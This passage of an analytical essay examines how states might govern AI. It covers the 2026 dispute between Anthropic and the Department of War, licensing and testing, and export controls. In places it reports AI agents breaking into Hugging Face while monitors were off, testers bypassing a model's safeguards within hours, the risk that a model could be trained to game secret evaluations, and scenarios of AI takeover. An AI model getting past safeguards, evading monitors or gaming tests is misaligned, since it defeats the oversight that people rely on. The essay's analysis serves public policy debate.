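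Premise 2 requires that the state be able to defeat or recall any private force, but not that one person be able to use the state's force alone. Weber defined the monopoly as belonging to a community, and constitutional states already divide the power to use force among ministers, commanders, legislators and judges. Soldiers also share that power, though few constitutions say so. If AI replaces them, lawmakers will have to deliberately build into the law the restraint that came from having human soldiers.

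Keeping people in the forces that operate at home would do much to reduce this danger. The pressure to delegate to AI comes from competition with rival armies, which police forces don't face. A state could use AI heavily at sea or on a border and still require large numbers of human officers to make arrests, guard the legislature and control crowds. This would cost money, and it would fail if the president could order the AI forces home, so the ban on their domestic use would have to be built into their design and supply as well as written into law.

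Those forces could also refuse a short list of orders, such as closing the legislature, arresting its members or judges without a warrant, or retraining themselves to obey one person. Patel argues that AI should have a robust sense of morality so that it can refuse such orders. He mentions the East German border guards who did not shoot in November 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was false. But an army that follows its own conscience is uncomfortably close to the mutinous army in the last section, and Patel grants that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A narrower rule avoids some of this trouble by having the AI stop and wait for a court, and never act against the person who gave the order. Someone could still make it stop at the wrong time by feeding it false news of a coup, which is a reason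 to keep the list short and limited to actions at home.

Surveillance needs limits on searching data as well as collecting it, since the government may already hold the data or be able to buy it. The law could require a warrant before AI searches bulk records for a named person, and a log of every search that the courts and the legislature's own experts can inspect. The wording of the law won't be enough on its own. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected almost every American's phone records under a law that let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court approved. The public found out in 2013 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists. An agency staffed by AI would have no one like Snowden to expose it, so someone outside the executive would need the right to inspect its work.

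## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

A supplier can also restrain a government by selling it AI on the condition that the government avoids certain uses. Until early 2026, the US military bought Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under such conditions. Then the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop the conditions. The dispute led to two opposing court rulings and a public argument about whether a state can tolerate AI companies it does not control.

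### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 expanded the work with a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

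That autumn the Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to kill without supervision. He offered to help improve them, which might remove this objection. He objected to domestic surveillance because AI can combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The government may already buy this data legally, so meeting this objection would need a new law.

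The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026. Officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens. An Anthropic official later discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a contractor whose software included Claude. The executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Anthropic denied that it had objected. Also in January, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the Department's AI contracts.

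Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, remarking that the Department was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in the other.

On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments that needed time to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Late that evening OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified work. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk to national security, the Department's negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft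 and said the two sides were "very close".

### What the designation does in law

A literal ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic might have put the company out of business, because it rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all military contractors. But Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a ban. The formal designations were narrower and relied on two separate laws.

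| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in Congress in 2010 about tampering with imported technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may, among other things, manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| What the Secretary may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier's products from the Department's supply chain |
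| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify Congress. He cannot bind other agencies or forbid contractors from using the supplier's products in unrelated work. The 2018 law lets the Department remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the Department, but a cloud company can still host Claude for other customers.

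Dwarkesh Patel doubts that companies will be able to keep military and civilian work apart in this way. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he asks whether Amazon's cloud services would become a risk if Claude had written their code. He expects companies to use AI to build and run every product. If forced to choose, many might then give up their small Pentagon contracts rather than their AI supplier. The designation can do Anthropic serious harm only while most companies can do without Claude.

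### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California soon issued a temporary order in its favour, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

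Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every point. The Department had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Department was running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. The Department's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that the National Security Agency, part of the same Department, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, which is hard to explain if officials feared sabotage.

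The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that even if Anthropic shaped Claude with noble intentions, a later version might still refuse to do something the Department considered lawful and necessary. Keeping the old version would not solve the problem, because the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI safety.

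Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas is right that a supplier can threaten a military's independence without a hidden off switch. A model on the Department's own computers will keep working, but it may be badly out of date within a year, and the supplier decides how to train the next one. The same is true of OpenAI. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If selling a black box were enough to make a supplier a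 risk, the Department couldn't buy AI from anyone. Anthropic differed in that it had said in advance what it would refuse.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Department, makes a better case for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. A commander who doesn't know whether a planned operation counts as "autonomous" may avoid it. This is a good reason to end the contract, but it doesn't explain why the Department also had to stop its contractors from using Claude for, say, ordinary office software.

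On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. The broader designation therefore remains in force as of December 2026, although Lin has set aside the narrower one.

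*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Department was close to finishing the move of all its classified AI work to other suppliers. The move would take about seven months in total, and the country was at war for part of that time. This is one of the few real measurements of how much an army depends on a single AI supplier. Seven months would have been far too long if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off, but it could not do that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

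### Ben Thompson's argument from force

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who writes Stratechery, published his argument days after Hegseth's announcement. It can be set out in five premises:

1. Law works only where someone has the force to enforce it. No one can enforce international law against powerful states, so in practice those states decide who has broken it.
2. A few capabilities change what even the strongest state is free to do. The United States could bomb Iran, but it can't treat North Korea the same way because North Korea has nuclear weapons.
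3. AI may become as important as nuclear weapons. Amodei had suggested this himself in January, when he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. If so, a company that builds such AI and decides how others may use it is an independent power that could rival the US military.
5. No state will tolerate an independent power of that size.

Thompson concludes that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President.

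The third premise depends on AI becoming powerful enough to rival the military, which is far from certain. Thompson says that current models are obviously not that powerful, and he takes the nuclear comparison from Amodei rather than defending it himself. This makes the argument awkward for Amodei but less of a challenge to someone who never accepted the comparison.

The fifth premise is a prediction about what armed states do, and Thompson's views on what the United States should do are much milder. He does not want the government to destroy Anthropic, and he calls the designation an extreme measure. He wants elected officials rather than company executives to set the rules for military AI. He shares some of the worry about surveillance and recommends new laws and stronger oversight to address it.

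This distinction is easy to miss because Thompson repeats the phrase "might makes right". If that were a moral principle, Anthropic would be right to take over as soon as it built an AI that could beat the army. The argument makes sense as a warning to executives who might forget that governments can use force, but it gives a judge or a voter no reason to think that Hegseth was right.

The first premise also holds less well inside a country than between countries. Lin commands no soldiers, yet she set aside a decision by the head of the Pentagon. American officers obey the President because they accept a constitution that puts him in command, and that constitution also gives power to courts. At South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, the stronger side lost because its special forces doubted that it was acting lawfully and held back. Law needs force, but as long as a government's force is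 made up of people rather than machines, it depends on those people caring about the law.

Neither of Thompson's two options had come about by December 2026. Anthropic had kept its limits and lost the work, but it was still in business, and the government was still discussing other projects with it in August. This suggests that while several companies sell similar models, a government has a third option, which is to buy from someone else. It doesn't refute Thompson, who was writing about AI that could rival an army.

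### Noah Smith on warlords and Palmer Luckey on elections

Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, says that Thompson's argument has to win. He holds that a state can no longer make laws if a private force can defeat it, so he thinks the dispute is not really about contracts or private property. He imagines Anthropic alone controlling a superintelligence that obeys its owner. Amodei would then be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. If several companies had such systems, their leaders would be warlords, and governments would survive as relics under their rule. In Smith's view, Anthropic must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it.

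This goes further than Thompson's prediction, because a state that can't enforce its laws can't protect anyone. But Smith moves too quickly from a possible future to the current dispute. He equates keeping full control of frontier AI with owning nuclear weapons. Anthropic had offered to let the Department do almost everything it wanted, and had acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Refusing to help with two kinds of operation is far from being able to stop them, and doesn't challenge the state's monopoly on force.

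If Anthropic handed an obedient superintelligence to the government, the official who commanded it would have the power that Smith fears Amodei would have. Smith criticises the Trump administration for lawlessness but doesn't explain how the state would keep that official in check. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance and weapons that never refuse an order, which are two of the main means by which such an official could escape those checks.

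Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, makes a democratic argument instead, in a post that Thompson quotes. "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" he asks. He points out that contract terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a system is defensive if it protects a ship during an attack, or a fleet parked off the coast of a country that considers the fleet a threat. Whoever interprets the contract makes military policy, and if that person is a chief executive, voters can't remove them.

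Luckey sells autonomous weapons to the military, so he has an interest in the answer. But his argument is in some ways better than Thompson's or Smith's, because it doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes and would apply equally to a contract for lorries. An incident in the negotiations also supports it. The Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack shouldn't have to call a company for permission, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operations.

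However, someone would also have to interpret "all lawful uses", and that would be the Department's own lawyers. After the phone-records programme that Snowden exposed, voters can't assume that the executive interprets the law as their representatives intended. Officials who answered to two elected presidents had also agreed to Anthropic's terms, so the company did not impose them.

### Dean Ball's reply

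Dean Ball made that last point in his essay "Clawed", which Smith quotes at length. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, which took over much of Anthropic's role at the Pentagon. EconTalk (2026) introduced him that March as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball and Patel both signed a brief to the D.C. Circuit in support of Anthropic.

Ball agrees with the Department that it doesn't sound right for a private company to limit what the military does with technology. Contracts routinely restrict how the military may use what it buys, for example by capping the number of people who can use a program or the load an aircraft can carry, but Anthropic's limits seem to him more like policy than technical constraints. He thinks the military probably shouldn't accept such terms and companies probably shouldn't ask for them. The Biden administration did accept them, as did the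 Trump administration until it changed its mind. Ball considers the contract perhaps unwise but not illegal.

Ball thinks the proper response to an unwise contract is to cancel it and explain publicly why. The Department could have done this quickly, but instead it threatened Anthropic with a label meant for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. Ball thinks every investor will have understood the message: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He sees this as an attack on private property, because full ownership includes the right to refuse to sell.

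He also distinguishes democratic control from government control, which is an answer to Luckey. An elected president can use a power that voters never meant to give him, and a department can act in ways that Congress would reject if asked. Democratic control also includes legislatures, courts, a free press and citizens who can refuse to take part. On this view, Lin's ruling was as much an exercise of democratic control as Hegseth's order. Luckey could answer that a decision by a company's chief executive is still no substitute for any of these forms of control, and Ball largely agrees.

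Ball's remedy of cancelling the contract protects the state's independence only if another supplier is available. The Department had OpenAI's agreement within hours but still needed months to switch. If one company were far ahead, cancelling its contract would mean fighting with inferior AI, so the company's refusal would amount to a veto.

### Patel's reply

Patel agrees with the Department about the contract and says he would probably have refused the deal if he were Defense Secretary. He asks readers to imagine a Democratic administration buying Starlink access from Elon Musk, who reserves the right to cancel it if he decides that Congress has not authorised a war. Although the condition sounds reasonable, no military can let a supplier shut off something the military relies on, especially a supplier it distrusts.

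He objects to what came next. He says Americans want to stay ahead of China in AI so that free societies can defend themselves, and a government that destroys companies for declining to sell would be adopting the system it claims to be resisting. He doesn't accept that elections change this, and says nobody has a duty to help an elected leader put citizens under mass surveillance or punish them for their politics.

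Patel quotes Thompson's claim that the United States would have a strong incentive to destroy a private company that made nuclear weapons and dictated terms to the military. He accepts this for a company that was the only maker of such weapons, but argues that AI is much more like industrialisation than like a weapon, because it changes every part of the economy. He adds that several companies can make AI, so the government can't plausibly claim that it must override one company's rights to get it.

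He makes one large exception. If a single organisation became capable of building robot armies and superhuman hackers, with a lead that might let it take over the world, he agrees that it could not be a private company. He says he disagrees with people like Thompson because he expects many competitive companies, while they expect one or a few. If Cotra's scenario of a runaway leader began to happen, Patel would therefore agree with much of Thompson's position.

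### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Nobody has found a worthwhile civilian use for a nuclear bomb, though the US government spent about twenty years looking for one, so banning private bombs took nothing useful from the public. Putting AI under the same control would take a valuable tool away from about a billion people. Patel points out that industry also produced aerial bombing and chemical weapons, and that free countries responded with rules on particular weapons instead of seizing every factory. This analogy understates the risk from AI a little, because turning a car factory into a bomb factory takes months and is hard to hide, whereas a model that repairs software can also attack it. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison than nuclear bombs or industry, since American companies own and run reactors under government licences but may not own bombs.

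Even loosely competing suppliers hold much less power over the state than a single supplier would. Only one government could build an atomic bomb in 1945, whereas Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other AI vendors to choose from. Suppose each capable supplier has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular military use, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is then 50 per cent with one supplier, 12.5 per cent with three and less than 2 per cent with six. Real refusals wouldn't be independent, since companies compete for the same researchers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the chance of every supplier refusing would be higher than these figures.

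AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years and large factories to produce, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only enough computers to run it. Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. Patel expects many developers to match the best models of early 2026 within twelve months. A company's advantage in AI is therefore less durable than a nuclear arsenal, and destroying the company would not destroy the capability, because others would soon have it. Easy copying makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons, but it also makes a private monopoly less likely. Thompson partly recognises this. He thinks open-source AI is ultimately safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI, an argument few people would make for spreading nuclear weapons.

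Nuclear weapons protect North Korea because other governments fear what it might do if attacked. Hegseth and Trump showed no such fear of Anthropic when they publicly insulted it, threatened it with criminal penalties and cut off its contracts. Models have become much better at hacking since then, and the companies' unreleased systems are stronger still. But there is no public sign that an American official has dropped a lawful order for fear of an AI company's systems, as Mexico's government did in Culiacán for fear of a cartel.

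The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore fails for the AI of 2026, most clearly on capability and the number of makers. Both could change within a few years, perhaps quickly if AI research speeds up. Civilian use is a more lasting difference. Even an AI that could defeat an army would presumably also treat patients and run power grids, so a government would have much more reason than it had with nuclear weapons to control only the dangerous uses.

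### What follows without the comparison

Several of the Department's claims don't depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon. A military can refuse to rely on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as Ball and Patel both say. Luckey is right that private contracts are a poor way to decide what the military may do. If one company did pull far ahead, its independence from the state would be a problem whatever its executives intended. A government can reasonably prepare for that by testing models and keeping several suppliers.

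A state could be justified in destroying or taking over a company for refusing certain work only if the company were already a rival to the state. In February 2026 Anthropic was a vendor that the Department could replace, so its refusal did not justify either step. The dispute alone is not enough to support calls to nationalise AI companies.

Even if the comparison held, it would not justify singling out Anthropic. A private company with the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal would be just as dangerous if it had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, because it could break its promise once it was strong enough. OpenAI agreed to supply the Department and has models about as capable as Anthropic's. A government that really feared a rival power would want control over both companies, which the designation does not give it in either case.

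Thompson and Patel make similar recommendations on domestic surveillance. Thompson wants new laws and accountable oversight, and Patel wants laws and norms that forbid the government from using AI for mass surveillance and censorship. Patel admires Anthropic's refusal but thinks it can't prevent mass surveillance for long. He expects that by 2028 the government will be able to monitor camera feeds with an open model, without needing any company's consent. A statute would still bind the Department, whichever model it used.

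## Testing, licensing and emergency powers

Premise 4 is mostly about what officials may do to AI companies, rather than how officials may use AI. A model can endanger people who never bought it, so a government may want to inspect it, delay its release or take it off the market. The government can do all of this without owning the company. But a ban burdens the developer far more than a month-long inspection does, so an argument for inspection does not by itself justify a ban.

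Three questions help to show which powers premise 4 supports:

- Does the power address a danger that the government has stated?
- Would a milder power do?
- Who checks how officials use it?

Officials should have to name the danger because otherwise, as Rothbard feared, any risk could justify any amount of force. They should also be asked whether milder powers would work, because under Huemer's rule a state may use only the minimum coercion that will prevent a disaster. Locke objected to kings judging their own cases, so they should also be asked who does the checking.

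### Tests and licences

In a pre-release test, a developer lets officials or outside experts use a model before the public gets it. The testers measure its dangerous abilities, for example by giving it a simulated network to attack, and try to get past its safeguards. The government learns about the dangers before release, and the developer has time to fix the problems the testers find. Under a licensing system, the developer also needs an authority's approval to release the model.

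Amodei bases his June 2026 proposals on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers and can ground the aircraft later. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would go to an outside tester, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would measure four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

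An AI tester that relied on developers for its income would have a conflict of interest. The FAA allowed a similar conflict when it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After one of the planes crashed in October 2018, the others kept flying for more than four months, until a second crash brought the deaths to 346. The government could reduce the conflict in AI testing by choosing the testers itself.

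A licence that applies only at release also leaves a large gap, because it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had not released, and a company planning one of Cotra's private arsenals would not want to release anything. Amodei wants models tested for loss of control and automated research, but he describes a power to block deployment. Unless the law counts internal use as deployment, a company whose model failed the test could go on using it for its own research.

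### Bank-style supervision

Dean Ball's suggestion of borrowing from bank supervision would help close this gap. American regulators keep examiners permanently assigned to the largest banks. They read internal records, question staff and give the bank a confidential rating. If they find a problem, they usually tell the bank privately to fix it, and they can issue a binding order if it doesn't. An AI supervisor with similar access could see which models a company was using internally and how far ahead of its competitors it was. It could also check who could change a model's training.

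This kind of supervision also fits Ball's view that early rules lock in mistakes, because examiners can change what they look for every month. But supervision works only if examiners act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen many of its problems and had not forced the bank to fix them. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

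Secrecy makes such failures hard for the public to notice. A committee of the legislature could receive the supervisor's reports in private, and an inspector general could check whether companies had acted on the warnings. Without this oversight, a supervisor who became too friendly with a company, or too obedient to a president, might go undetected for years.

### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

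Licences and supervision would need new laws in the United States, but export controls already exist. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce can impose the licence requirement by private letter if it finds that an activity may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

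Export controls work better on chips than on models because a chip is an object that somebody has to ship. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on open-weight models have to operate at some chokepoint before publication. A company can cut off access to a closed model, but it may not know which of its users are foreign.

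The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, lets the president require companies to fill government orders before their other business. Congress passed it during the Korean War. Another part of the act allows the government to demand information from industry, and President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

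The Act has several limits. A company may turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied Claude without restrictions. Before rationing a product in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying an order is $10,000, although an executive could also go to prison for a year. Because the Act is meant to address shortages, it would suit a government that couldn't get enough AI to defend its networks, but not one that wanted a dangerous model off the market.

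### The June order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told officials to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it, and can work with the government to choose the first outside users. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

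On paper this is a mild power aimed at a stated danger, but it covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. A month's delay also gives defenders less time. At the short end of the lag that AISI found, an open model catches up with a closed one after four months. If the government has sole use of the closed model for the first month, hospitals and banks get three months instead of four to find and repair their weaknesses.

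Outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works, because the administration has kept it secret. It finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that officials had largely left out open-source developers. After Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents, the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it made in September.

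In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters particularly to Britain because AISI depends on American companies for access to the best models.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something useful from some of them. But attackers would gain nothing from knowing which official makes the decision, how long the decision may take or how a company can appeal.

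Ball also worries that secret testing may place the best models under the intelligence agencies. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so if it had sole access for a month to a model that finds unknown software flaws, it would have a reason to keep some of them secret. That month would also be a short period of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

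Supporters of the order can reply that the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, and that the order requires limits on how officials use the models. A civilian body could still run the tests with the NSA's advice and report every flaw it found to the software companies. Britain does something similar. AISI belongs to the science ministry, gets technical help from the NCSC, and publishes many of its results. The United States seems to have moved the other way. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

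### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, including filters against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software. The same day, Xander Davies of AISI posted that its testers had got malicious answers to single questions from Fable 5 within a few hours, and that after two more days their method sometimes worked for attacks with several steps (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

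On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company switched off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

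Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after hearing of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

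### Whether the withdrawal was justified

AI-assisted hacking is a real danger, and AISI's results were a better reason for concern than the Amazon report. But the government never publicly stated its reasons, and the order did not fit the danger well, because Americans can misuse a model as easily as foreigners can. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American hackers could still have used Fable 5, while some of the engineers who could repair it would have lost access.

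A milder power would probably have worked. Anthropic already sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every request about computer security there until it had fixed the filter, which would have left Fable 5 available for medicine, law and ordinary programming. Officials might reasonably reply that on 12 June they didn't know how far the bypass went, and that an attack can't be undone. That could justify switching the model off for a few days, but nearly three weeks is harder to justify if models still on sale could do the same things.

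Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and nobody outside the government and the companies has seen all the evidence. Anthropic says that Commerce's own testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But in its post it discusses only the Amazon method in detail, and an attacker might have found the more powerful method that AISI was developing.

The order did worst on outside checks. Just Security points out that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis is the 2018 export law, which exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary rules under which companies can challenge a government agency in court. Just Security also calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since Commerce usually restricts sales to particular buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI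 developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality.

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had already named a supply-chain risk. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out while the administration keeps its reasons secret, so secrecy harms even officials who act in good faith.

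### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a law

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay lasted 12 days and nobody lost access to a model they were already using, so it was a much milder step than the withdrawal of Fable 5. OpenAI still objected to the precedent. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it does not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

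A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's model is not entirely free to refuse a request, so the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the testing programme involuntary licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. It describes how an administration could, in secret, give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's.

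The James Madison Institute adds that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. The first might be sensible safety measures, and later ones might concern the model's output on politics.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects that Congress never granted the power or set limits on it. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required approval before release without an existing law or a new one from Congress. A company could test that argument in court, but it would have to sue the government while needing its goodwill for the next release.

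### The promise at the White House

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should check it too. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

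This covers some of what a release licence leaves out, because the monitoring also applies during training. But the agreement adds no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

In 2023 companies agreed to have their models tested for national-security risks, among other things. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later Congress has not passed such regulations. Researchers who scored the companies on their public evidence gave them an average of 17 per cent for protecting model parameters from theft, and gave 11 companies zero. A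 company may protect its models without saying so, but then outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise.

Voluntary rules have the advantage that companies can agree to them in weeks and change any that turn out to be useless. Amodei has found that most of the compliance work on Anthropic's own safety rules can go into requirements that matter very little, and a law would be harder to correct. A public promise can also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the September agreement as a start.

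Self-policing is weakest when safety measures would put a company behind its competitors. OpenAI, for example, was not using its reasoning monitors during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reporting by companies has proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, government power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally. These demands are modest, since they would let the government find out about future break-ins without giving it any say over which models a company may sell.

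### Vague dangers

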